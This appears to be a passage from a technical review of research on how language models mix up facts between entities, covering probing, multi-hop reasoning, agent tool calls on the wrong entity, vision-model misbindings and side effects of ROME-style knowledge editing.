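The model processes "Alice prepares" before it reaches the object. The word "food" completes the facts about both people, so the model probably has to store both facts at that word or shortly afterwards. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with 400 prompts. They started the answer themselves, for example with "Alice is the one who prepares", and checked whether the model continued with the right object. They discarded answers that named neither object, so every remaining error was a recombination that gave a person the wrong one of two objects from the text.

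Qwen3-32B barely did better than chance. Much larger or more capable models also struggled, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. (A score of up to 75% is not a sign of success, because a model could get there by storing one fact per object and guessing the other.)

Most of the models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each person comes after the object. All three versions have the same content, so the difficulty must come from how the words are arranged. The most likely reason is that two facts share a token, but the researchers couldn't look inside the closed models to find out how they avoid the problem. Those models might store two facts on one token or spread them over neighbouring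 tokens.

The models also had to answer immediately. A model that reasons step by step could first rewrite the sentence as four simple ones, so current models may make this error less often in practice than the test suggests.

Information can leak between entities in simpler sentences too. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a prompt gave each of two objects one colour in reality and another in a painting. In Qwen and Pythia models, the hidden state for one object revealed the other object's colours almost as well as its own. The small difference disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The models seem to return to the original sentence when asked a question instead of keeping a separate record of each object, so this leak need not cause an error. Frontier models still answered such questions with many facts to track.

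### When a wrong answer hides the right one

A model that pairs a detail with the wrong entity may no longer represent the right pairing, or may still represent it in its hidden state but fail to use it. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

Each trial gave the model a list of eight entities with a task for each, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then a question about one entity's task. The researchers drew new pairs for every trial, so a model couldn't have learned the answer in training. They counted whichever of 25 possible task words the model rated highest as its answer. A wrong answer could be a word that wasn't in the prompt, so not every error was necessarily a recombination.

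They then trained a probe to read the correct task from the hidden state at the end of the question, using one third of the trials for training, one third to choose the best layer, and one third for testing. Picking at random from the eight tasks in the prompt would give an accuracy of 0.125. On trials that the models got wrong, the probe's accuracy averaged 0.196 above chance (95% confidence interval 0.101 to 0.296), so it identified the correct task in roughly a third of those trials.

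The average covers only 14 models because two made too few errors to measure, and results varied widely among the 14. When the model was wrong, the probe recovered the right answer 65% of the time for OPT-1.3B but only 8% for Pythia-410M. Among the 14, the probe tended to recover a larger share of errors in models that did better on the task.

A probe could score well just by detecting which tasks were in the prompt, or which came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. The probe's prediction followed the entity in the question, and its accuracy averaged 0.371 above the baseline.

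**Detection.** If the probe and the model disagree, the model is more likely to be wrong. The researchers turned this into a score:

score = probe's confidence × (+1 if the probe and the model agree, −1 if they disagree)

If the model answers "paint" and the probe reads "cook" with a confidence of 0.8, the score is −0.8, a strong warning of an error. This score detected errors better than the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-rated answers. AUROC rose by 0.079 (confidence interval 0.036 to 0.126), and 13 of the 16 models improved. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, so the benefit came from the disagreement between the probe's answer and the model's.

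The score also did 0.065 better than a check of how often repeated samples agreed, but only 0.025 better than the entropy of the model's output, and the second difference could be due to chance. Computing entropy doesn't require a probe or access to hidden states, so the new score's practical advantage is uncertain.

The researchers also used the probe to change the model's answers, pushing the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's whenever the two disagreed. They tested this on eight models, using a different version of the task with six pairs and a longer distraction. Accuracy rose in all eight, by an average of 0.168 (confidence interval 0.066 to 0.280). The table gives the results in per cent.

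| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3 | 75.2 | 67 | 93 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3 | 69.3 | 65 | 79 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7 | 76.0 | 63 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 47.2 | 29 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0 | 41.5 | 31 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7 | 28.7 | 10 | 86 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7 | 90.7 | 38 | 97 |
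| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0 | 89.7 | 52 | 94 |

Random pushes of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of errors, so the direction mattered. This is better evidence than the probe results alone because it shows that the models' answers respond to the information the probe reads. However, the method also made 3% to 36% of the correct answers wrong.

The repair didn't transfer well either. In a second implementation with a fixed layer and strength, it corrected 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four others. On versions of the task where a later instruction changed a pair, the probe recovered barely more correct answers than chance would.

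The task is also quite artificial. Every answer is a single word, and the probe needs hundreds of labelled examples of the same kind of question. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 97.9% right on the original task with eight pairs, which left about four errors in each test of 200 trials. Today's frontier models would presumably find eight pairs easy, so we can infer little from these results about the errors they make on harder material.

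Still, the right answer was in the prompt in this experiment, and traces of it often remained in the hidden state even when the model gave a different answer. In the earlier work, where associated errors were hard to distinguish from correct answers using probes, the model had to recall a fact from training. Some recombinations may therefore be easier to detect when the facts are in the prompt.

### The right tool on the wrong person

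A binding error can do more damage when a model acts on it. An AI agent can send emails, edit documents and change appointments by calling software tools. If a user asks it to email Alex about a launch, it might call the correct tool but send the message to a different Alex.

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested this on five models (two Amazon Nova models, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) using 60 office tasks. With the four methods that required the agent to act, the models never picked the wrong tool but acted on the wrong entity in 24% to 26% of runs.

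The errors came from only a few kinds of request, although these rates look alarming. The table shows how often the agent acted on the wrong entity with the direct method, in which the model received only the request, the tools and the available records.

| Kind of request | Wrong entity (%) |
|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 0 |
| Several versions of a document | 0 |
| Similar customer accounts | 0 |
| Near-duplicate records | 0 |
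| People or things with the same name | 20 |
| Same name in several systems | 20 |
| Depends on time or date | 100 |
| No way to tell which one is meant | 100 |

The published rates imply that the last two kinds caused 65 of the direct method's 78 errors. When there was no way to tell which entity the user meant, the researchers counted any action as wrong, because the agent should have asked. Such an error is closer to a guess than to a mix-up. If all five models fail every request that depended on time, the intended event may have been less obvious than the researchers assumed. The errors with shared names are the clearest cases of confusion between entities, but they numbered only 13, including those across systems.

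Two other methods let the agent ask for clarification or hold back unless it had enough evidence for one entity. Both eliminated wrong-entity actions but also reduced task completion. The less strict method lowered the share of completed tasks from 74.0% to 31.7%. In every hundred runs, it prevented 26 wrong actions and held back about 42 right ones. That may be acceptable when the agent is deleting files, but probably not when it is only opening them.

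### One object's colour on another

The most direct measurements of mix-ups come from models that answer questions about images. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images with groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as cars, cups or people, and asked 9,580 questions about them, such as what colour the leftmost car is or where the red car is.

A wrong answer counts as a *misbinding* if it matches another object in the same group. For example, if the leftmost car is blue and the middle one is red, answering "red" when asked about the leftmost car is a misbinding. If no car in the group is the colour that the model names, the answer counts as a different kind of error.

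This definition of recombination works for any task where all the entities and their attributes are known. It requires no access to the model and no judgement about why the error occurred. The table shows the results in per cent. "Adjacent" is the share of misbindings in which the detail belonged to an object next to the right one.

| Model | Correct | Misbindings, of all answers | Misbindings, of wrong answers | Adjacent |
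|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4 | 34.0 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2 | 19.0 | 65.8 | 80.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3 | 18.6 | 67.1 | 77.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7 | 14.0 | 60.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 13.7 | 56.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5 | 9.3 | 50.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.1 | 5.8 | 29.2 | 78.4 |

The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus, made fewer misbindings than the open ones. Misbindings also made up a smaller share of Gemini's errors, whereas we would expect a larger share if better models mainly eliminated inventions.

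Xu and colleagues found that 77% to 85% of the models' mix-ups were between adjacent objects, and they take this as evidence that neighbours compete, as they do in long lists of facts. Picking another object at random would give a share of about 60% across all the group sizes, because most groups had only three objects, and in a row of three, two-thirds of all possible mix-ups are between neighbours. The models' shares are clearly higher than chance, but only by about 20 percentage points.

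Some of the matches must also be coincidences. Suppose there are ten common colours and four cars of different colours. If a model picks a wrong colour for one car at random, it will pick the colour of one of the other three cars a third of the time. On questions about position, a wrong answer that names any place in the row always matches another object.

The researchers' follow-up test suggests that such coincidences matter. They cropped each image to the object in question plus a narrow margin and asked the models for its colour. LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate fell from 34.3% to 15.2%, so the other objects had clearly been interfering. InternVL3's rate hardly changed (13.6% to 13.4%), although little of the other objects remained in view, so many of its apparent misbindings were probably misread colours that happened to match another object's. Gemini's rate rose slightly, from 7.2% to 9.0%.

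Asking models to list all the objects and their colours before answering reduced InternVL3's misbindings by 4.4 percentage points but lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 22.6 points.

To use this definition well, researchers should compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance. This is fairly easy when an image or prompt contains only a few entities, but much harder for facts from training, because almost any wrong answer will match some entity the model has read about.

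## Why can a model know two facts and still join them wrongly?

Most of the tests so far asked for one fact at a time. A *two-hop question* needs two, and the answer to one is the subject of the other. "Who was the father of Marie Curie's husband?" combines these facts:

- (Marie Curie, husband, Pierre Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, father, Eugène Curie)

Pierre Curie is the *bridge entity*, the middle term that the question leaves out. Several wrong answers to this question would be recombinations:

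- **Pierre Curie.** The model finds the bridge entity but doesn't go on to look up his father.
- **Władysław Skłodowski.** He was Marie Curie's own father, so the model has skipped her husband.
- **Henri Becquerel.** He shared the 1903 physics prize with the Curies and appears with them in many texts, but he wasn't Pierre's father.

A made-up name would be an invention. The name of a real man with no connection to the Curies would probably be a guess.

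Models often fail such questions even when they answer each part correctly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older open models on questions with two to four hops, and on each fact separately. The table, based on the paper's counts, covers only the questions for which a model got every separate fact right. It shows how often the model still got the combined question wrong.

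| Facts to combine | GPT-J-6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 41% |
| 3 | 73% | 59% |
| 4 | 81% | 59% |

The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

### How a model gets from one fact to the next

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The song leads to John Lennon, and Lennon leads to Yoko Ono. In their account, the model answers in two stages:

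1. The early layers work out who "the performer of Imagine" is. By the end of that phrase, the hidden state represents Lennon.
2. Later layers use that information to look up Lennon's spouse.

The order matters because information moves only upwards through the layers while a model produces a token. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have retrieved his spouse have already run. To test this, the researchers copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and resumed the computation from there, so the model could try the spouse lookup again. This corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

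A right answer doesn't prove that a model went through both stages. "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together in many texts, so a model could connect them without using Lennon, which researchers call a *shortcut*. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which accuracy fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed questions with shortcuts. The kind of bridge entity also matters. The best models of 2024 combined facts far more often when the bridge was a country than when it was a year.

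Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both routes, a real two-step process and shortcuts. A shortcut relies on association, much like overshadowing. It gives the right answer if the subject's best-known associate happens to be the answer, and a recombination if not.

### Why the second fact can be out of reach

The most complete explanation of the failure comes from a model small enough to study in full. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world. (This is a different group from the one that studied overshadowing.) The world's 2,000 entities and 200 relations were written as symbols, and it contained 40,000 facts.

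The training data contained every fact, along with 273,600 two-hop examples that the researchers built from only 95% of the facts. They tested the model on new two-hop questions with each possible mix of *chained* facts, which had appeared in two-hop examples, and *isolated* facts, the remaining 5%, which had not. The table gives accuracy in per cent for this model and for a modified "looped" design, which the researchers also trained on real facts from Wikidata.

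| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model, symbols | Looped model, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Isolated | Chained | over 80 | 97 | 98 |
| Chained | Isolated | almost 0 | 97 | 79 |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0 | 84 | 66 |

The standard model first memorised its training examples. Much later it learned to answer new combinations of chained facts, and later still it could start a chain with an isolated fact. Even after 3.5 million training steps, it couldn't end a chain with one, although it had learned that fact and could produce it when prompted directly.

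To find out why, Zhang and colleagues first converted hidden states into symbols to locate the bridge entity. The hidden state at the first relation clearly represented the bridge by layer 5, and the final answer began to emerge at the second relation after that.

They then tested whether the model represents an entity in the same way however it reaches it. "Marie Curie's husband" and "Irène Joliot-Curie's father" both lead to Pierre Curie, so if the model represents him the same way in both cases, replacing one hidden state with the other should not change its final answer. The researchers made such swaps at layer 5 and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Early in training it usually didn't. Swaps with states from chained facts began to work when the model learned to answer new combinations of those facts. Swaps with states from isolated facts began to work later, when the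 model learned to answer questions that started from such facts. Replacing the state with random noise ruined the answers, which shows that the model depended on that state.

The first hop therefore worked for both kinds of fact, so the problem had to be in the second. To study the second hop, the researchers tried to predict the model's final hidden state from its layer-5 state with a linear function. This worked almost perfectly for single facts, which suggests that the lower layers had already found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output. It worked much less well for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to retrieve the bridge entity and look up a fact about it. When the researchers blocked the upper layers from attending to the bridge, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to almost zero, while a similar block in those layers had little effect on single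 facts.

A model can have a fact and be unable to use it in a two-hop question because of where the fact is stored. A fact that the model learns in isolation ends up in the lower layers. The model uses those layers to find the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and must then look up the second fact in the upper layers. The upper layers have no copy of that fact unless training included it as the second step of a chain.

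In the looped design, the bottom four layers and the top four layers share parameters. The model in effect runs through one set of layers twice, so anything it can look up on the first pass is also available on the second. Sharing parameters forces the model to represent a bridge entity much as it would represent the same entity in the input. The cosine similarity between the two representations rose from about 0 to 0.81.

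The improvement was large but incomplete. A looped model built like Llama scored only 54% on symbols and 62% on real facts when both facts were isolated. Elsewhere, the paper reports about 60% for the eight-layer looped model on the same test with symbols, so the 84% in the table probably comes from a deeper version. Developers also can't simply add the loop to a finished model, because it changes how the model has to learn.

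Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found the same obstacle in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using small GPT-2 models trained on made-up biographies of 100,000 people. Each person had one friend, one enemy and attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. Models trained only on separate facts correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but about 1% of questions that required two facts, such as "When was X's friend born?".

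The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people. With the best mix of formats, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to 76%. For everyone else, it stayed at 1–2% under all nine formats they tried. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so both facts about these people were isolated, as in the last row of the table above. Statements that left out the bridge entity helped a lot, but statements that named it were useless by themselves, probably because the models could learn each half separately. No format taught the models to answer three-hop questions.

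The largest of these models had 774 million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a frontier model can do. It does show that knowing the facts isn't enough, and that practice on some people doesn't give a small model a skill it can apply to others.

### Does a model really take one hop at a time?

Models trained on ordinary text may not follow such an orderly sequence. Liu and colleagues studied this in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B by copying a hidden state into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the state contained. They could then find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. If the model takes the hops in order, each bridge entity should become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer.

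On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable before the answer. In Llama, the bridge became readable at layer 4.6 on average at the end of the subject's name, and the answer at layer 10.1 at the end of the question. On four-hop questions, the order partly reversed. The answer was readable at layer 4.2 at the end of the question, but the first bridge didn't appear at the subject's name until layer 5.6.

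The researchers call this *layer-order inversion*. They propose that the model recalls many related things at once, some of them from the wording of the question rather than from the previous hop, and that attention in later layers selects an answer from these. They think that recalling a later fact early can influence the final choice.

They tested this by disturbing hidden states in the early layers. In GPT-J, disturbing the states near the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing those at the subject. In Llama, which got more of the questions right, disturbances near the end had much less effect. Weaker models seem to rely more on guesses based on the words near the end of the question.

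The model may not have worked out an answer that is readable early. If a question asks for a continent, the wording alone leaves only a few candidates. The inversion also didn't occur on two-hop questions, so it doesn't contradict the results from the eight-layer model. But it does mean that a strict sequence of lookups is a poor general description, and that popular associates can end up in the answer in another way. If the final words of a question bring up a plausible candidate before the model has followed the chain, the model may answer with that candidate.

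### Facts from separate documents

Researchers can rule out shortcuts by teaching a model made-up facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented marriages and birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. For 450 such chains, the training data included two-hop questions, which ask where a person's spouse was born, to show the models the task. For another 243 chains, the models learned only the separate facts and then had to answer the two-hop questions.

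All four models could state the separate facts and usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two open models gave the right city about as low a probability as a city from some other question, so their output showed no detectable sign that they had tried to combine the facts.

Storing the two facts in the wrong order could stop a model from joining them, but it can't explain a complete failure. If Hay's birthplace is stored in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies the spouse too late to look up the birthplace. But facts spread at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training layers 0–12 on the marriages and layers 12–24 on the birthplaces, and accuracy on immediate answers didn't improve. Rewarding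 the model for representing the spouse at the right moment didn't help either.

Llama did combine the facts some of the time when they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also combined some pairs when only one fact was new. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined perhaps a third of the pairs for which it recalled both facts.

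Balesni and colleagues didn't explain why combining a new fact with a real one is easier than combining two new facts, but results from the eight-layer model suggest a reason. That model could use an isolated fact as the first step in a chain but not as the last. In the Scala example, the new fact comes first and the real fact second. Ordinary pretraining text has probably referred to the real fact's subject indirectly in many contexts, so the upper layers may have learned the fact in a usable form. Nobody has tested this explanation on Llama.

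Balesni and colleagues offer a hypothesis about the complete failure. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it receives "Hay" as an input. To answer a two-hop question, the model must use the output of one lookup as the input to the next, and the two representations of "Hay" may not match. A mismatch would also explain why storing the facts in the right layers made no difference.

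### The reversal curse as a binding problem

The same mismatch may explain a simpler failure, called the *reversal curse*. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the model represents Mary Stone in its lower layers when she is the subject of a question and in its upper layers when she is the answer, and fails to treat the two as the same person. Binding here means connecting two representations of one entity, rather than matching people to details within a prompt.

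When Wang and Sun gave each entity a single symbol of its own, standard transformers learned to reverse facts quite well. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure that averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a right answer in second place counts as 0.5. Wang and Sun then gave the entities overlapping two-part names, like human first names and surnames, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. The facts and the rule were unchanged, so the difficulty must come from the step between names and entities.

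They identify a second problem, which they call *entanglement*. Let *a* and *b* be a model's representations of two entities, and α and β the patterns of activity that produce them. For a training step of size η that reduces an error L, the change in *a* is roughly

Δ*a* = −η ‖α‖² ∂L/∂*a* − η (α · β) ∂L/∂*b*

The first term is the correction meant for *a*. The second is a share of the correction meant for *b*, and it grows with the overlap α · β. If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap is 0.4, then 40% of the correction meant for *b* also changes *a*. Two people with similar names are likely to have overlapping patterns.

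Wang and Sun studied how entanglement interferes with reversal, and didn't test whether it makes models swap facts between people. But the equation describes a plausible way for identities to become merged. The damage would occur during training, so the model could make the error even if its later recall worked properly.

A different design, which predicts the representation of the next entity instead of its name, reversed many facts. It did worse in deeper models, and in some of those its performance fell almost to zero when 20 entities shared each part of a name. Adding a memory layer that keeps entities apart improved the results considerably. Both fixes require researchers to know where entities appear and which names refer to which entities, and ordinary text doesn't supply that information. The successful designs for reversal and for two-hop questions all make a model represent an entity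 in the same way whether it is an input or an output.

### What written reasoning changes

A model can get around this mismatch by writing down the bridge entity. If it first writes "Marie Curie's husband was Pierre Curie", the name becomes part of its input, and the lower layers can then handle the second hop, finding Pierre's father, as they would any single-fact question.

Reasoning before answering prevents most of these errors when the model has to join two simple facts. On one set of two-hop and longer questions about real facts, Claude Opus 4.5 got about 97% right when it could reason first. When it had to answer immediately, it got fewer than a third of the two-hop questions right.

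Longer chains are harder. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop questions, each of which includes a calculation. One asks which party in the home country of *Candida*'s playwright was founded *x* years before 1968, where *x* is the number of three-member committees that a group of seven can form. A model has to get from the play to Bernard Shaw and then to Ireland, work out that there are 35 committees, and find the Irish party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. The models chose from four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

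| Model | Immediate answer (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0 | 72.1 |

Some of the remaining errors came from missing facts. When a model got three of the four steps wrong separately, written reasoning didn't help. But even when models got all four steps right separately, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly when answering immediately, and about 82% with written reasoning.

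The remaining 18% can't all be failures to join known facts. The separate steps were also multiple choice, so a model that didn't know a fact would still guess right a quarter of the time. Some errors in the full question must also be mistakes in arithmetic. When models answered immediately, mistakes carried forward from earlier steps explained only a small share of last-step errors. The models got the last step wrong 33.0% of the time when they relied on their own earlier answers, and 28.3% when Gu and colleagues supplied the correct ones.

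Recent models can also join more facts without writing out their reasoning. In tests from January 2026 that avoided obvious shortcuts, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way, while the original GPT-4 answered about 10% and 4%. Gemini got these scores when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed each question, which gave it more positions to compute at. Without them it scored 46% and 18%. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions with four or five hops.

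The trend extends beyond questions about facts. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, performed on 43 benchmarks when they couldn't reason in writing before answering. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The question length at which frontier models reach that success rate has doubled about once a year since 2019, so we can't infer what current models can do from the chance-level results of small models in 2024.

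### Recombinations or guesses?

Failed composition seems to produce both. The made-up marriages are the best evidence of guessing. The models had learned that the answer should be a city from the training data, but gave the right city no more probability than an unrelated one. This measurement shows no sign that the models had partly worked out the answer, though it doesn't rule out a consistent preference for a particular wrong city.

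For facts learned in ordinary training, there is more evidence that what the model has recalled interferes with its answer. Pan and colleagues describe research that traced many two-hop errors to the bridge entity, whose influence in the upper layers outweighed that of the right answer. Asked who was the father of Marie Curie's husband, a model making this error would answer with the husband, Pierre Curie. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in questions whose separate facts the models had answered correctly. Even in the deepest layers, the right answer was sometimes no more prominent than the bridge entities. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that when DeepSeek V3, a much larger model, gave a wrong sum of two recalled numbers, its hidden states contained both numbers but not their sum.

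None of these studies counts how many wrong answers are bridge entities, facts about the original subject, popular associates or unrelated names. Neither the eight-layer model nor the multiple-choice questions allowed invented answers.

With open questions, researchers could fairly easily count how often a wrong answer matches the bridge entity or the subject's own attribute, because they already know every fact in the chain. They could then ask the same question about other people to see how often those names come up anyway. If a model names Władysław Skłodowski only when the question is about Marie Curie, it is drawing on what it has learned about her, but if it names Becquerel as every French physicist's father-in-law, it is guessing.

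## What happens to related facts when one fact in a model is changed?

Researchers can also study how facts interfere inside a model by changing one fact, which they call *knowledge editing*, and seeing what else changes. Developers would like to use knowledge editing to update models without retraining them, but most tests insert false facts, which a model can't already have learned. For example, researchers might deliberately create a recombination by editing a model to call Lionel Messi a citizen of Germany.

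They can then look for errors they didn't intend:

- **Other facts about the subject change.** The model also gives Germany as Messi's birthplace. This is a new recombination that involves the inserted object.
- **Other subjects change.** The model calls Neymar a German citizen too, which is also a recombination with the inserted object.
- **The change doesn't spread far enough.** When asked for the capital of the country Messi is a citizen of, the model still answers Buenos Aires. It now has a mixture of old and new facts.
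- **Unrelated facts break.** The model no longer knows who wrote *Hamlet*. Whether this is a recombination depends on what it answers instead.

Many tests record only that an answer is wrong, so they can't separate these errors. Editing requires access to a model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models. The largest of these models has 31 billion parameters, and several of the others date from 2019 to 2023.

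### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats part of an MLP layer as a lookup table. The last step of an MLP multiplies an incoming vector *k*, the *key*, by a matrix of weights *W* to produce an outgoing vector *v*, the *value*:

*v* = *Wk*

At the end of a name, the key identifies the subject and the value carries what this layer has learned about it. To make Messi a German citizen, ROME goes through three steps, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) also applies to a model that isn't a transformer:

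1. **Find the key.** ROME runs the model on "Lionel Messi is a citizen of" and records the key *k*\* at the last token of his name.
2. **Find the target vector.** It replaces the value at that point with a new vector and adjusts this by gradient descent until the model predicts "Germany". The result is *v*\*.
3. **Change the weights.** It adds a matrix to *W* so that the key for Messi now produces the target vector: (*W* + Δ)*k*\* ≈ *v*\*.

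The second step minimises

L(*v*) = −(1/N) Σ log P(Germany | *v*, prompt *t*) + KL(new predictions, old predictions)

where the sum runs over N versions of the prompt with different opening text. The first term rewards the vector for producing "Germany". The second penalises it for moving the model's predictions far from what they were.

The matrix in the third step has *rank one*, which means that it is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. The simplest version that works is

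Δ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\*ᵀ*k*\*)

Multiplying this by *k*\* gives the missing difference, *v*\* − *Wk*\*. If another subject's key has the same length as Messi's and a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it, that subject's value shifts in the same direction by a tenth as much. ROME uses a weighted version of the formula that changes the values for other keys less.

The formulas also suggest why other facts about Messi are at risk. A model processes text from left to right, so it computes the key for "Lionel Messi" before it reaches "is a citizen of". A sentence that starts with his name and goes on to his mother or his first club produces the same key, and therefore the same edited value. Only the later layers can use the relation to determine whether "Germany" is relevant.

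### When the new object sticks to the subject

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Causal Path Alignment* (posted in 2025 and revised in 2026), studied how often the later layers fail to do this. In their example, the edit that makes Messi a German citizen also corrupts what the model knows about his family. They call the problem *subject-dominant memory interference* and blame the target vector, which they think ties the new object to the subject whatever the relation:

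P(*o*\* | *s*, *r*) ≈ P(*o*\* | *s*)

Here *s* is the subject, *r* the relation and *o*\* the inserted object. Suppose the edited model gives "Germany" a probability of 90% after "Lionel Messi is a citizen of". If the two sides were exactly equal, the model would also give "Germany" a probability of 90% after "Lionel Messi's mother is". In real edits the two sides aren't exactly equal, since edited models keep many of a subject's other facts.

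To see where the link forms, the researchers first measured how strongly each hidden state affected the loss while ROME searched for the target vector. In GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states at the end of the subject and the end of the relation had the strongest effects. In Qwen, both remained important throughout the search. ROME could therefore have used the relation.

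They then used *causal tracing* to see what the edited model relied on. This method adds noise to a prompt so that the model loses the answer, restores one MLP output, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. After editing, the effect of restoring an MLP output rose steeply at the end of the subject and much less at the end of the relation. For "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux" in GPT2-XL, the largest effect among the subject's tokens rose from about 0.2 to 0.8, while the effect at the relation's tokens hardly rose.

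Some of that rise was bound to happen, because ROME writes the new object into the MLP output at the end of the subject, and restoring this output brings the object back. The stronger evidence comes from the researchers' remedy, which changes only how ROME finds the target vector. The revised method first looks for a hidden state at the end of the relation that leads the model to predict "Germany", then for a vector at "Messi" that produces this hidden state, so that the new fact has to pass through the relation.

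The table shows the results for 2,000 edits. Relation specificity here measures whether the inserted object stays out of the subject's other facts, and higher is better.

| Model | Relation specificity, ROME (%) | Relation specificity, with remedy (%) | Successful edits, ROME (%) | Successful edits, with remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 45.7 | 72.2 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 52.8 | 83.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
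| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.7 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.9 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

This is the clearest evidence that editing one fact creates further recombinations, because the score concerns the inserted object specifically, not errors in general. The results don't include unedited models, so some of the shortfall may be unrelated to the edit. But the remedy helped so much that the target vector must be responsible for a large part of it. The remedy also improved two other editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, by 18 to 27 percentage points.

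Using only the first half of the remedy caused the opposite problem. The model linked the new object to the relation regardless of the subject, and its score for leaving other subjects unchanged fell to between 20% and 35%. In the Messi example, the model would have described many other people as German.

Keeping the inserted object out of an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. On a second benchmark, the remedy reduced how often edits to GPT-J disrupted unrelated answers, from 53.1% to 7.8%. But the probability of the correct answer rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%, and in Qwen2.5-7B it fell slightly, from 9.3% to 8.5%. The remedy may therefore replace some recombinations with other errors. It also worked less well when the test phrased facts as questions. In that format, GPT-J learned only 87.1% of the new facts, compared with 99.9% under plain ROME.

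### What leaks into ordinary text

These tests score answers to prepared prompts. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked at longer text instead. They made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B and gave the original and edited models the same prompts. One language model read some of the paired responses and described a possible difference between them. Another used this description to guess whether the original or edited model had written each of a set of new responses. The researchers kept only descriptions that made these guesses more accurate than chance, after a statistical correction for the number of tests.

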